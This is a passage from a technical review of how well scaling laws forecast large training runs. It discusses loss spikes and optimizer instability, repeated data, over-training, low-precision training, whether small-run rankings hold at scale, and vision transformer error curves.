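This pulls log Z toward zero, which keeps the logits from drifting. Chen and colleagues also stabilized training by switching only the output layer to a simpler optimizer, SGD with momentum. All the remedies they compared kept the rounding error small, which supports their explanation.

Marin had a related problem with its 8-billion-parameter model. The loss started to rise late in training, when the learning rate was already low but the output layer's weights had become very large. Lowering the learning rate seems to have triggered the problem, although that is the usual first response to instability. Adding z-loss fixed it, according to the team's log, *916 Tootsie Deeper Spoonbill*.

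### Adam updates that become too large

Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradient g and one of the gradient squared:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

It then changes the parameter by −η·m/(√v + ε), where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v gives all parameters steps of similar size, however large or small their gradients are.

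This goes wrong when v is out of date. Suppose a gradient has been steady at 1 and jumps to 100. With β₁ = 0.9, m rises to 10.9. If β₂ is 0.999, v averages over roughly a thousand steps, so √v rises only to 3.3 and the step is 3.3 times its normal size. If β₂ is 0.95, √v rises to 22 and the step is about half its normal size. Several earlier studies stopped spikes by lowering β₂, as Wortsman, Liu and colleagues note in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023). *COPUS* (2026) describes the same lag when a developer enlarges the batch partway through a run. The learning rate rises at once, while v still reflects the old gradients.

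A low β₂ is not a complete cure. Meta used 0.95 for a model with 546 billion parameters, and its loss still spiked repeatedly. Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning*, trace this to the constant ε, which was 10^(−8):

1. As training goes on, gradients in some early layers shrink below ε. A steady gradient of 10^(−9) produces an update of only 0.09 times the learning rate, so those layers almost stop changing.
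2. Since the layers barely change and the batches are very large, their gradients become nearly the same at every step.
3. The rest of the network keeps changing, until some batch produces a gradient well above ε in the stalled layers. At 10^(−7), a steady gradient gives an update of 0.91 times the learning rate, ten times as large.
4. Whole layers now take almost full-sized steps at once, in a direction only weakly related to the one that would lower the loss. The loss rises, the gradients grow, and the next step is larger still.

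The process usually ends when the gradients start to vary again, but the theory doesn't explain why the loss sometimes doesn't recover. The spikes were prominent at 546 billion parameters, moderate at 65 billion, and absent at 30 and 7 billion. That fits the theory, but the largest model also had more than three times as many layers as the smallest and was trained on batches 32 times as large.

Another explanation is that the learning rate η is too high for the local curvature of the loss. At the bottom of a valley with curvature λ, each step of plain gradient descent multiplies the distance from the lowest point by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is above 2, every step overshoots by more than the last. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) illustrates this with a two-parameter loss, (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2, whose valley gets steeper away from its middle. At the middle, where both parameters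 equal 1, the curvature is 2 and any learning rate below 1 is stable. At w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1/3, the learning rate must be below about 0.22. The paper lists as an open problem whether this overshooting causes the spikes in large runs.

### Is the data to blame?

PaLM 540B had about 20 spikes, according to *COPUS*, though Molybog and colleagues report dozens. Google's engineers restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped about 200 to 500 batches, and the spike did not recur. When they trained the model on the skipped batches from a different point in the run, no spike occurred. The spikes therefore came from the combination of particular batches and a particular state of the model and optimizer, not from the data alone.

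*K2-Horizon* provides a larger version of this test, because two pairs of its models (7B and 32B, and 3.7B and 36B) saw identical batches at every step. The table counts all spikes, including those in training that the team later discarded. A rollback here means going back further than the latest regular checkpoint.

| Model | Spikes | Share on discarded stretches | Rollbacks | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps |
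|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 67 | 3% | 3 | 0.5 |
| 3.7B | 226 | 0.4% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 7B | 509 | 21% | 43 | 3.9 |
| 32B | 105 | 5% | 13 | 1.2 |
| 36B (4B active) | 33 | 9% | 5 | 0.5 |
| 375B (23B active) | 376 | 59% | 40 | 8.9 |

The 7B model had almost five times as many spikes as the 32B model on the same data. The 375B model was the least stable, but the 7B model came second, so instability did not simply increase with size. The 375B count is somewhat inflated because the system sometimes resumed repeatedly from one checkpoint and hit the same spike each time. Five of six attempts to get past step 199,538 failed within a few steps of it. Training got past that step only after the engineers went back 3,500 steps and approached it from a slightly different state.

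Bad data can still cause spikes. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early spikes in Mellum 2's training to abnormally repetitive text, such as a single token filling the whole context. Skipping data is a reasonable fix in such cases. But when Chen and colleagues skipped the batches that triggered spikes in their small models, they only postponed the next spike, even when they also restored the optimizer's state.

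### Runs that needed rescuing

Hardware failures repeatedly interrupted the training of Meta's OPT-175B. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports at least 35 manual restarts due to these failures over two months and estimates more than 70 automatic ones. *opt 175b*, a page that draws on Meta's public logbook, estimates that the job was running 52 to 59% of the time.

The loss also diverged several times. Meta's engineers responded by lowering the learning rate and restarting from an earlier checkpoint. Early on they also lowered the gradient clipping limit, above which gradients are scaled down, from 1.0 to 0.3. They tried replacing Adam with plain SGD, but progress soon stalled and they switched back. The starting learning rate may have been part of the problem. Meta had generally lowered it as its models grew, to 0.00008 for the 66-billion-parameter model, but then set it 50%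 higher for the largest model.

GLM-130B, a Chinese and English model from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, failed more than 30 times in preliminary trials at about its full size. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *GLM-130B*, found that attention scores grew too large for FP16, a 16-bit format that can't hold numbers above 65,504. They also noticed that the gradient usually jumped a few steps before a collapse, and that the jump usually started in the embedding layer, which converts tokens into vectors. They removed most of the spikes by cutting that layer's gradient to a tenth. The final run still diverged three times late in training, and they recovered it each time by shrinking the embedding gradient further.

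Marin's 32-billion-parameter run, the best-documented recent case, scaled up a recipe that had been stable at 8 billion parameters. When spikes appeared, the team tightened gradient clipping from 1.0 to 0.2, then capped unusually large updates, and then skipped them. These measures made the spikes less severe but didn't stop them, and by step 80,000 the team could no longer avoid them. Rebuilding the optimizer's state helped for a few thousand steps, and switching to the Muon optimizer delayed the instability only slightly.

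Marin then loaded the model's weights into an otherwise identical architecture with QK-Norm added. The loss jumped at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens, under half a percent of the training so far, and the spikes disappeared. The restart also warmed up the learning rate again, but the spikes had returned after earlier restarts without QK-Norm, so QK-Norm was probably what stopped them.

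The team admits that its success at 8 billion parameters had made it overconfident. A trial run at 70 billion parameters had also been stable without QK-Norm, so even testing a larger model had not revealed the problem.

### Provoking the failures in small models

Wortsman and colleagues studied these problems with less compute by raising the learning rate in small models. At high enough rates, these models showed both the attention collapse and the output drift seen in large runs, and the same remedies worked. With QK-Norm, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3, hundreds of times higher than usual for that size.

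Without QK-Norm, larger models diverged at lower learning rates. This helps explain how a recipe can work at every small size and then fail at a larger one. In the following invented example, the highest stable learning rate falls by a factor of four with each tenfold increase in size, while the recipe lowers its learning rate by only a factor of two.

| Parameters | Highest stable learning rate | Learning rate in the recipe | Safety margin |
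|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.032 | 0.002 | 16× |
| 100 million | 0.008 | 0.001 | 8× |
| 1 billion | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 4× |
| 10 billion | 0.0005 | 0.00025 | 2× |
| 100 billion | 0.000125 | 0.000125 | None |

The first four models train normally, and their losses could fit a power law exactly. A developer would see the shrinking margin only by training some of the small models at learning rates that make them fail.

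Making a model deeper seems to reduce its training stability faster than making it wider. Wortsman and colleagues found that adding layers made the final loss more sensitive to the learning rate than widening them did. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports that, in a family of chemistry models, networks with fewer than ten layers had no spikes, and that spikes became more common as depth increased.

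The team also predicted an instability before observing it. It recorded the largest attention logit in the first layer at step 2,000 of each run, and fitted a quadratic curve relating it to model size at each learning rate. Every run with a logit above 10,000 had diverged. At a learning rate of 0.01, the curve predicted that the logit would exceed 10,000 at the next model size, 4.8 billion parameters. The team then trained that model. It diverged, and its logit was close to the predicted value.

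This is stronger evidence than a held-out test, but it is only one success, in a setting without QK-Norm and with a fairly high learning rate.

The threshold of 10,000 is also less certain than the forecast suggests. When the researchers forced large logits on a model with 10 million parameters, its loss began to get worse at around 1,000. By 10,000, it did worse than a version with no attention layers. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct works well with logits of 4,800, so a forecaster who used a threshold of 1,000 would have stopped a good run.

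### Can developers forecast instability?

Failures that develop slowly can probably be predicted. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) cites earlier work in which the largest attention logit grew steadily during training, often almost linearly. If it rises from 100 to 200 over 10,000 steps, a developer can estimate that it will reach 1,000 after 80,000 more. Rounding error in the output layer may also help predict failures, since Chen and colleagues saw it grow by orders of magnitude before each one. They have not yet used it to predict the failure of a larger model.

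Wortsman and colleagues also looked for problems nobody had reported. They found that gradients shrink as models grow and that they were approaching Adam's ε, the condition from which the theory of Molybog and colleagues starts. Lowering ε from 10^(−8) to 10^(−15) improved the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model, while raising it to 10^(−6) made the model diverge. Small runs can also be used to identify risky data. Meta left parts of the Pile out of OPT's training text because those parts tended to cause gradient spikes in a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

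Fast spikes are much harder to predict. In the largest *K2-Horizon* model, a rise in the gradient helped predict a spike only in the last ten steps before it, and the team suspects that this rise is already part of the spike. The rise could trigger an automatic response, but it comes far too late for planning.

A run that is stable early can still become unstable later. In *K2-V2*, the vast majority of spikes fell in the first 40% of training. In the *K2-Horizon* runs that held the learning rate at its peak, only 43 to 67% of spikes came that early, and the team thinks the constant learning rate is the reason.

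A predictable loss curve does not guarantee a stable run either. Four of the *K2-Horizon* models, from 3.7 to 36 billion parameters, followed nearly the same curve once the team divided each model's loss by its final value. One of them was the 7B model, which had 43 rollbacks. A prediction of its curve from the 3.7B model would have been right about the loss but given no warning of the instability.

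### How should interrupted runs count?

A fair track record should include both the share of launched runs that finished as planned and the forecast error for the runs that did. Medical researchers handle a similar problem by counting every patient who entered a trial, including those who dropped out. If a developer makes ten forecasts, abandons three of the runs and predicts the other seven to within 1%, its record is seven accurate forecasts out of ten.

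| What happened | Does the final loss test the curve? | Did the run finish as planned? |
|---|---|---|
| Restart after a hardware fault | Yes | Yes |
| Rollback with the same settings | Yes, if the developer reports the discarded compute | Yes, but at a higher cost |
| Unplanned change of settings or design | No | No |
| Run abandoned | No | No |

Compute discarded in rollbacks matters when the claimed forecast error is small. Suppose a developer discards 10% of a run's compute this way. On the earlier example curve, with a loss of 2.00 and a floor of 1.7, counting that compute or leaving it out changes the forecast by about 0.24%, slightly more than the whole error of Marin's Delphi forecast.

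Rollbacks also make a published loss curve look better than the full run was, because engineers return to an earlier checkpoint when the loss looks bad, and the curve shows only the stretches they kept. *K2-Horizon* discloses that 69% of the spikes in the 375B model's first phase of training were on stretches the team had discarded.

Unplanned repairs can also distort held-out tests. They may partly explain why Choshen and colleagues predicted the loss of the largest OPT model badly. Meta changed that model's learning rate several times during training, which clearly affected its validation loss, and the scaling law could not account for these changes. The prediction would have been unreliable anyway, because it was based on a single smaller model.

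## What happens when the data, precision or recipe leaves the fitted range?

A forecast can miss even when training goes smoothly if the large run differs from the small ones in more than scale, such as by repeating text more often or using fewer bits for each number. The miss comes either from this difference in conditions or from a formula with the wrong shape. To tell which, one can retrain the small runs under the large run's conditions and refit the formula. If the new forecast is accurate, the difference in conditions caused the miss; otherwise, the formula did.

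### Repeated data

The Chinchilla formula assumes that every training token is new. When text runs short, developers make several passes through the same data. To measure how this repetition affects loss, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters for *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion tokens.

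Their law replaces the token count in the Chinchilla formula with a smaller, effective count:

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15.

| Passes | Tokens processed | Effective tokens | Average value of a token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4U | 3.7U | 93% |
| 16 | 16U | 10.5U | 66% |
| 44 | 44U | 15.1U | 34% |

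Under this formula, extra passes eventually stop helping but never do harm. In practice, they can do harm because a model starts to memorize its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. Some models trained for 44 epochs finished with a much higher loss than the law predicted. Muennighoff and colleagues knew about this but left it out of the formula because they expected suitable training settings to prevent it.

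The formula itself failed there, because no choice of constants lets it predict a rising loss. The problem is not rare. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that about a quarter of the repeated-data runs they could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, instead count repeated tokens in full and add a penalty to the loss. In its simplest form the penalty is P·R·N/U, where P is a fitted constant, so it grows with the number of extra passes and with the number of parameters per unique token. They tested a more flexible version by training the model that each law recommended. These are the results for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP:

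| Law | Recommended parameters | Passes | Measured loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

Following the new law also gave the best results at the other two budgets tested. This is better evidence than a close fit, because the laws implied different choices and the runs showed which choice was best.

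The safe number of passes over the training data depends on the run, though people often quote four as the limit. Chai and Xiong found that a token in the second pass was worth 87 to 102% of a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after four or five passes in runs of up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. With a fixed corpus of a billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to about 4 for a 2-billion-parameter one. A developer who used the small model's best number for the large one would repeat the text far too often.

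Some of the apparent harm from repetition comes from the training settings. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) followed the recipe of Lovelace and colleagues on 100 million tokens. The lowest loss was 3.35 at about 10^19 FLOP, beyond which the law predicted that more compute would raise the loss. The recipe keeps weight decay and similar settings the same at every scale, although larger models and longer repetition need much stronger weight decay. When Baron and colleagues retuned these settings for each scale and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models, the loss fell to 3.27 at 10^19 FLOP and below 3.20 at ten times that compute. The predicted rise in loss was therefore largely due to the recipe. Lovelace and colleagues' own data had given some evidence of this, since weight decay ten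 times the usual strength cut the harm from repetition by about 70%.

Repetition also distorts small experiments on how to mix different kinds of text. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) looked for the best mix of web text and WikiText for a 1.17-billion-parameter model. WikiText is a set of good Wikipedia articles with only 117 million tokens. A trial with a sixteenth of the training tokens repeats WikiText a sixteenth as often, so a WikiText-heavy mix looks much better than it would in the full run. The share of web text chosen this way was off by 85 percentage points. When the team also cut WikiText to a sixteenth of its size, so that it repeated as often as in the full run, the error fell to 10 points.

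The conditions clearly caused the error here, but matching the full run's repetition isn't always enough to correct it. For a 30-million-parameter model, matching increased the error of the single-trial estimate from 25 points to 55. For the largest model, a trend fitted to four unmatched trials came within about 1.4 points of the actual result, although those trials together used 94% as many tokens as the full run.

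In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the training data the same number of times at every scale and fitted an ordinary power law to models with 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Its forecasts for larger models were still too optimistic. This suggests that the form of the curve is at fault, because it can't account for the same repetition harming larger models more. Their own law, which includes text quality and repetition, predicted the loss for runs of up to 7 billion parameters and 425 billion tokens with an average error of 0.15% and a worst error of 0.96%. They calculated the loss from scores on five benchmarks.

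### Over-training

A developer who fits a law only at 20 tokens per parameter can't tell from those runs what the loss will be at 200. At a fixed ratio, parameters and tokens grow together, so if their exponents are similar, the runs determine the sum of the parameter and data terms in the Chinchilla formula but not how much each contributes. Suppose the terms add up to 0.6 nats and both exponents are 0.3. Training the same model on ten times the data halves the data term, which lowers the loss by 0.1 nats if that term was 0.2 and by 0.2 nats if it was 0.4. Both splits fit the original runs equally well. The heavily over-trained 11-million-parameter model mattered so much in the forecasts by Gadre and colleagues because it supplied the information needed to separate the two terms.

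Fitting runs with many token-to-parameter ratios at once avoids this problem but reveals another. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) used the Farseer runs, a public set of 404 models with 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters. They sorted the runs into 14 groups by tokens per parameter, held out the eight in each group that used the most compute, and fitted several laws to the rest. The table gives the average error on the held-out runs.

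| Law | 1.8–7 tokens per parameter | 10–40 | 56–158 | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla formula | 1.52% | 3.47% | 1.94% | 2.34% |
| Skaling | 0.45% | 0.88% | 0.42% | 0.60% |
| A separate power law for each group | 1.32% | 0.77% | 0.86% | 0.99% |

Surprisingly, the Chinchilla formula was least accurate near the compute-optimal ratio, not on over-trained models. This is probably because it adds the effects of model size and data, so it predicts that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount for small and large models. In the Farseer runs, larger models gained more from extra data. A formula without this interaction errs in one direction when size and data are both large, as in the runs near the optimal ratio that use the most compute, and in the other direction when only one of them is large.

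Videau and colleagues add one constant, k, to allow for the interaction:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1 this is the Chinchilla formula. Their fits gave values between 0.31 and 0.45 on the two main datasets.

A good fit within the range didn't guarantee accurate predictions beyond it. On a second set of runs, which the team trained itself, the Chinchilla formula explained 99.2% of the variation within the fitted range, but its predictions for three runs about ten times larger were off by 5.2% on average. Skaling's were off by 0.7%. The two formulas were closer on the seven largest Farseer runs, with errors of 2.5% and 2.3%, and on the original Chinchilla data Skaling's extra constant made almost no difference. For a developer who has already settled on one ratio, a power law fitted at that ratio works about as well as Skaling.

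*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) gives a rough idea of how these departures compare. It refits the Chinchilla formula to several published sets of runs, each time leaving out roughly the tenth that used the most compute. The typical error on the omitted runs was 2.3% for the original Chinchilla models, 3.7% for the partly over-trained set by Gadre and colleagues, and 9.3% for the repeated-data models of Muennighoff and colleagues. Even the law designed for repeated data had an error of 8.3% on that last set. The sets differ in other ways, so not all of the difference in error comes from over-training or repetition.

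### Numerical precision

Chips run faster when each number has fewer bits, but rounding makes training less exact. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, proposed that a model trained at low precision behaves like a smaller model. Their loss formula multiplies the parameter count N by

(1 − e^(−P/γ))³

where P is the number of bits and γ is a fitted constant. If γ were 2, an 8-bit model would behave as if it had 95% of its parameters, and a 4-bit model as if it had 65%. A developer could make up for the loss by training a larger model.

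"Scaling Laws for Precision" also covers models that developers train at high precision and compress afterwards. Compression does more damage the more data a model has trained on, and eventually extra training makes the compressed model worse. An accurate forecast of the original model's loss can therefore be misleading about the compressed version people use, especially if the developer over-trained the original.

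*Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) applied Kumar and colleagues' formula for low-precision training to floating-point runs and found that its predictions deviated significantly from the measured losses. Kumar and colleagues had worked with integer formats, according to *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026). Floating-point formats divide their bits between a number's size and its digits, so two formats with the same number of bits can round quite differently.

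In *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026) point out that some rounding error may not shrink with scale. Suppose a model has one weight, its loss is (w − ¼)², and the computer rounds w to a whole number before using it. The best rounded value is 0, with a loss of 1/16. But at 0 the gradient pushes the stored weight up until it rounds to 1, and at 1 the gradient pushes it back down. The push at 1 is three times as strong, so the rounded weight spends about a quarter of its time there. The average loss is therefore 3/16 rather than 1/16, however long training lasts.

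The law adds two constants to the loss, one for rounding when the model makes predictions and one for rounding when it calculates corrections to its weights. Its squared errors on held-out runs were up to 11 times smaller than those of earlier laws. In a 430-million-parameter model, the best fully 4-bit method raised the loss from 3.245 to 3.280, about 1.1%.

The importance of that gap depends on whether it shrinks with scale. On the example curve used earlier, closing a gap of 0.035 nats at a loss of 3.245 takes about 16% more compute. If the gap stayed the same size down to a loss of 2.00, closing it would more than double the compute needed, which could cancel the gain in speed.

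Kim and colleagues predict that the best precision rises with the compute budget. They present this as a break with earlier laws, although the 2025 floating-point study had already reported the same trend. Their largest model had 910 million parameters, so their prediction for large runs is a long extrapolation.

### Does the winner at small scale stay ahead?

Developers often use small runs to choose between two methods, where ranking the methods correctly matters more than predicting their losses accurately. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW, a standard version of Adam with weight decay, with ten alternatives. They measured each alternative's speed-up as the number of tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the number the alternative needs.

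Earlier papers had claimed that alternatives to AdamW could train models at least twice as fast, but many of these claims came from comparisons with a badly tuned baseline. For a 100-million-parameter model, raising the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. When Wen and colleagues carefully tuned both AdamW and its alternatives, the best alternatives were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at about 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. A law fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon, a leading alternative, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but they did not train a model that large. The ranking also changed with the amount of data. Muon was best at up to four times the Chinchilla amount, but two other optimizers, Soap and Kron, overtook it at eight times.

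The shrinking lead may be partly a tuning problem. At 1.2 billion parameters, the team took each optimizer's settings from a fitted trend and checked them with a full search only for AdamW. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) argues that the gains hold up if developers adjust the settings correctly as models grow, and found that several published rules for Muon's learning rate fail to do so. I think the question is still open. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that small runs alone cannot establish that a result carries over to larger scale.

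In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how often small training runs identify the better of two datasets for a larger model. They trained models of 14 sizes, up to a billion parameters, on each of 25 text collections. For every pair of collections, they checked whether the one that looked better at a small size also produced the better billion-parameter model, judged by the average score on ten benchmarks. The ranking at 150 million parameters was right for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, and took roughly 2% of the compute. Some mistakes are unavoidable because retraining the same large model from a different random start could shift its score on a benchmark by around two points.

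Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of a scaling law fitted to several model sizes, and none made better decisions than ranking the data collections at one size with the same compute. A fitted curve can account for rankings that change with size, but it also adds extrapolation error, which here seems to have at least offset that benefit. Changing the measure helped more. When they ranked small models by the probability assigned to the correct answer instead of by accuracy, decisions on five benchmarks, including MMLU and HumanEval, were more than 80% accurate with 0.01% of the target model's compute.

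Training settings also affect how well small runs predict which datasets will work better in large runs. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), the rank correlation between small and large runs was below 0.75 when the small models used standard learning rates and above 0.92 when they used much lower ones. The datasets and model sizes were the same in both cases, so a disagreement between small and large runs doesn't prove that the better dataset depends on scale.

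### How much tuning do the small runs need?

*Small-Scale Experiments* tested how much poor tuning alone can worsen a scaling law's predictions. It fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. At each scale, it tried different numbers of randomly chosen combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and kept the best.

| Configurations per scale | Result |
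|---|---|
| 4 | No law visible |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate a law |
| 64 | A clear law, but imprecise forecasts |
| 256 | An accurate law |

Small models need more searching than large ones because fewer settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would therefore include at least one that good 28% of the time for the smaller model and 73% of the time for the larger. Using the same small number of tries at every size tends to leave the smallest models less well tuned, so they look worse than they are, which makes the fitted curve too steep and the forecast too optimistic.

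Thorough tuning is practical at this scale. If data grow in proportion to model size, one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as about 1,000 runs with 34 million.

Even when small runs are well tuned, extrapolating from them is statistically uncertain. The researchers fitted the law several times to independent samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The curves agreed closely near the data but diverged farther out, because each fit gave a different estimate of the irreducible loss. Far beyond the fitted range, a comparison between two methods therefore depends mostly on uncertain estimates of each method's irreducible loss.

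In one case study, the design predicted to win at larger sizes depended on an assumption about the floor of each fitted curve. The study compared putting a Transformer's normalization layers before each main block (pre-norm) with putting them after it (post-norm). The field had taken nearly three years to settle on pre-norm. When each design had its own floor, the curves eventually crossed and post-norm came out ahead at sizes that had not been tested. When the designs shared a floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. The researchers chose pre-norm because it did better near the sizes tested and was easier to tune, and they gave little weight to the extrapolated crossing.

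## Have the curves for vision models held?

The curves for image classifiers have held at larger scales, but only when the formula included a floor on the error. A power law without a floor, fitted to mid-sized models, would have predicted an error of about 11% for the largest vision transformer of 2021, which misclassified 15% of the test images.

### How vision differs from language

Researchers usually score an image classifier by its error, the share of test images it labels wrongly. The standard test is ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. Some of the photographs have wrong or ambiguous labels, so even an excellent model can't reach zero error. By 2021 the best models were close to the lowest error possible on ImageNet. Language models also have a minimum loss, but in 2020 they were too far above it for anyone to measure it.

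Researchers train most large vision models on a collection of images much larger than ImageNet, then test them on ImageNet in one of two ways. In fine-tuning, they train the whole model further on ImageNet's training images. In a 10-shot test, they leave the model unchanged and fit a simple classifier to its output, using ten labelled images per category.

Labelled images are also scarcer than text. In *Scaling Vision Transformers*, Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) trained a 303-million-parameter model on 30 million images and again on 3 billion. After 60,000 training steps, the two versions scored 66.0% and 66.9% on the 10-shot test. With the smaller collection, accuracy peaked at 72.2% after 400,000 steps, or about 55 passes through the images, and had dropped to 67.2% after 4 million steps. With the larger collection, it reached 81.5%. A forecast based on the first 60,000 steps would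 have been almost the same for both.

### A curve that flattens at both ends

Zhai and colleagues trained models with 5 million to 2 billion parameters on 1 million to 3 billion images. The runs took from less than one to more than 10,000 core-days on Google's TPUv3 chips. The best error E at each level of compute C followed a power law over about two orders of magnitude, but the curve flattened at both ends:

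E = c + a·(C + d)^(−b)

| Training images | Test | c | a | d | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's private collection | Fine-tuned | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Google's private collection | 10-shot | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| ImageNet-21k (public) | 10-shot | 0.24 | 0.96 | 1.57 | 0.61 |

The constant c is the floor, and a and b play the same roles as in the formula for loss. The constant d flattens the curve at low compute, to reflect the fact that a model with almost no training still gets some images right. It shouldn't be taken too literally, because with no compute the fine-tuning constants give an impossible error of 139%.

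The training images changed both the slope and the floor. ImageNet-21k, with at most 13 million images, gave nearly twice the exponent of the private collection, but also twice the floor on the same test. A steeper curve can therefore level off at a higher error. *Reproducible Scaling Laws for Contrastive Language-Image Learning* (Cherti et al., 2022) found a similar dependence on data in models that match images with captions. OpenAI's models improved at different rates from open models of the same design trained on different data.

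Zhai and colleagues fitted these curves to runs that included their largest models, so the good fit is not a successful forecast.

### What a straight line would have predicted

The study's published scores allow a rough forecasting test based on five runs, all trained on the 3-billion-image collection and all near the best error for their compute. Their compute, estimated from the operations per image and the number of images seen, spans a hundredfold range, over which 10-shot error falls from 39.0% to 18.7%. A power law with no error floor and an exponent of 0.16 fits the five runs well. The table extends this fit to larger runs of the two biggest models, ViT-g (1.0 billion parameters) and ViT-G (1.8 billion).

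| Run | Compute relative to the largest fitted run | Forecast error | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-g, 1.2 million steps | 3× | 15.5% | 16.7% |
| ViT-g, 2 million steps | 5× | 14.3% | 16.1% |
| ViT-g, 6.3 million steps | 16× | 12.0% | 15.5% |
| ViT-G, 5 million steps | 23× | 11.3% | 15.1% |

The power law's forecast for ViT-G is 3.8 points too low. A forecast of no improvement over the largest fitted run would have been 3.6 points too high, so the power law did slightly worse than that baseline.

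Adding a floor to the formula and refitting it to the same five runs gives a much better prediction for ViT-G, just under 14%. This is still too optimistic, because the floor fitted to the five runs is 9 or 10%, while Zhai and colleagues found 12% with all their data. The mid-sized runs contain some evidence that the curve will flatten, but not enough to say exactly where.

*Scaling Vision Transformers* had one natural follow-up test, which came two years later.

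### Did the 22-billion-parameter model land on the curve?

Google's ViT-22B, which needed normalized queries and keys to train stably, has about 12 times as many parameters as ViT-G. Djolonga and colleagues trained it for about three passes over some 4 billion images. Counting repeats, that is a little over half as many images as ViT-G was trained on. By the usual estimate, training ViT-22B took about 6.5 times as much compute.

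That puts ViT-22B at 65,000 core-days or more in the units of the 2021 study. For that much compute, the fine-tuning curve gives an error between 9.0 and 9.5%. The measured error was 9.38%, which fits the curve. A straight line through the curve's values at 10 and 1,000 core-days would have given less than 7%.

The result confirms the flattening but is a weak test of the exact curve. ViT-G's error was 9.55%, so predicting no change would have been off by less than 0.2 points. ViT-e, with 4 billion parameters, had an error of 9.30%, slightly lower than ViT-22B's. The models also differed in training images and fine-tuning resolution, which could easily explain differences this small.

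Accuracy on ImageNet probably neared its ceiling while the models were still improving. On ObjectNet, a harder set of photographs of everyday objects, the error of the fine-tuned models fell from 27.5% for ViT-e to 23.3% for ViT-22B, even though the ImageNet curve showed little or no benefit from the extra size. Djolonga and colleagues also tested the models on 25 tasks with only a few examples per category, and on some of these, accuracy stopped improving with size. They suggest that ViT-22B's larger output may need stronger regularization (a penalty against overfitting) when there are so few examples.

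### Which formula extrapolates best?

Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, argued that researchers should judge a scaling formula by its error on larger runs rather than its fit to smaller ones. Their clearest example is a 110-million-parameter vision transformer. They fitted a power law with a floor to its 10-shot ImageNet error over the first 500 million training images, then tested the predictions between 1 and 2 billion images. An exponent of 0.24 fit the early data best, but an exponent of 0.40 gave the best predictions. The two curves were nearly identical within the fitted range, because a lower floor can make up for a smaller exponent.

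The team compared four formulas for the error ε after x training examples:

- a plain power law, ε = βx^(−c)
- a power law with a floor, ε = ε∞ + βx^(−c)
- a power law that levels off through a shift, ε = β(1/x + γ)^c
- their own formula, (ε − ε∞)/(ε₀ − ε)^α = βx^(−c)

In the last formula, ε₀ is the error from random guessing and ε∞ is the floor. The formula describes an S-shaped curve, which starts flat near ε₀, falls, and flattens again near ε∞. With α = 0 it becomes the power law with a floor. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues first checked it on an artificial problem in which they flipped 20% of the labels, so they knew the true floor. The usual formula extrapolated correctly only when they discarded the early part of the curve, while theirs did so with or without that part.

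On real models, they fitted each formula to the lower half of the range of x and tested it on the rest. The table gives the range of errors across models in log units, which are close to percentages when small.

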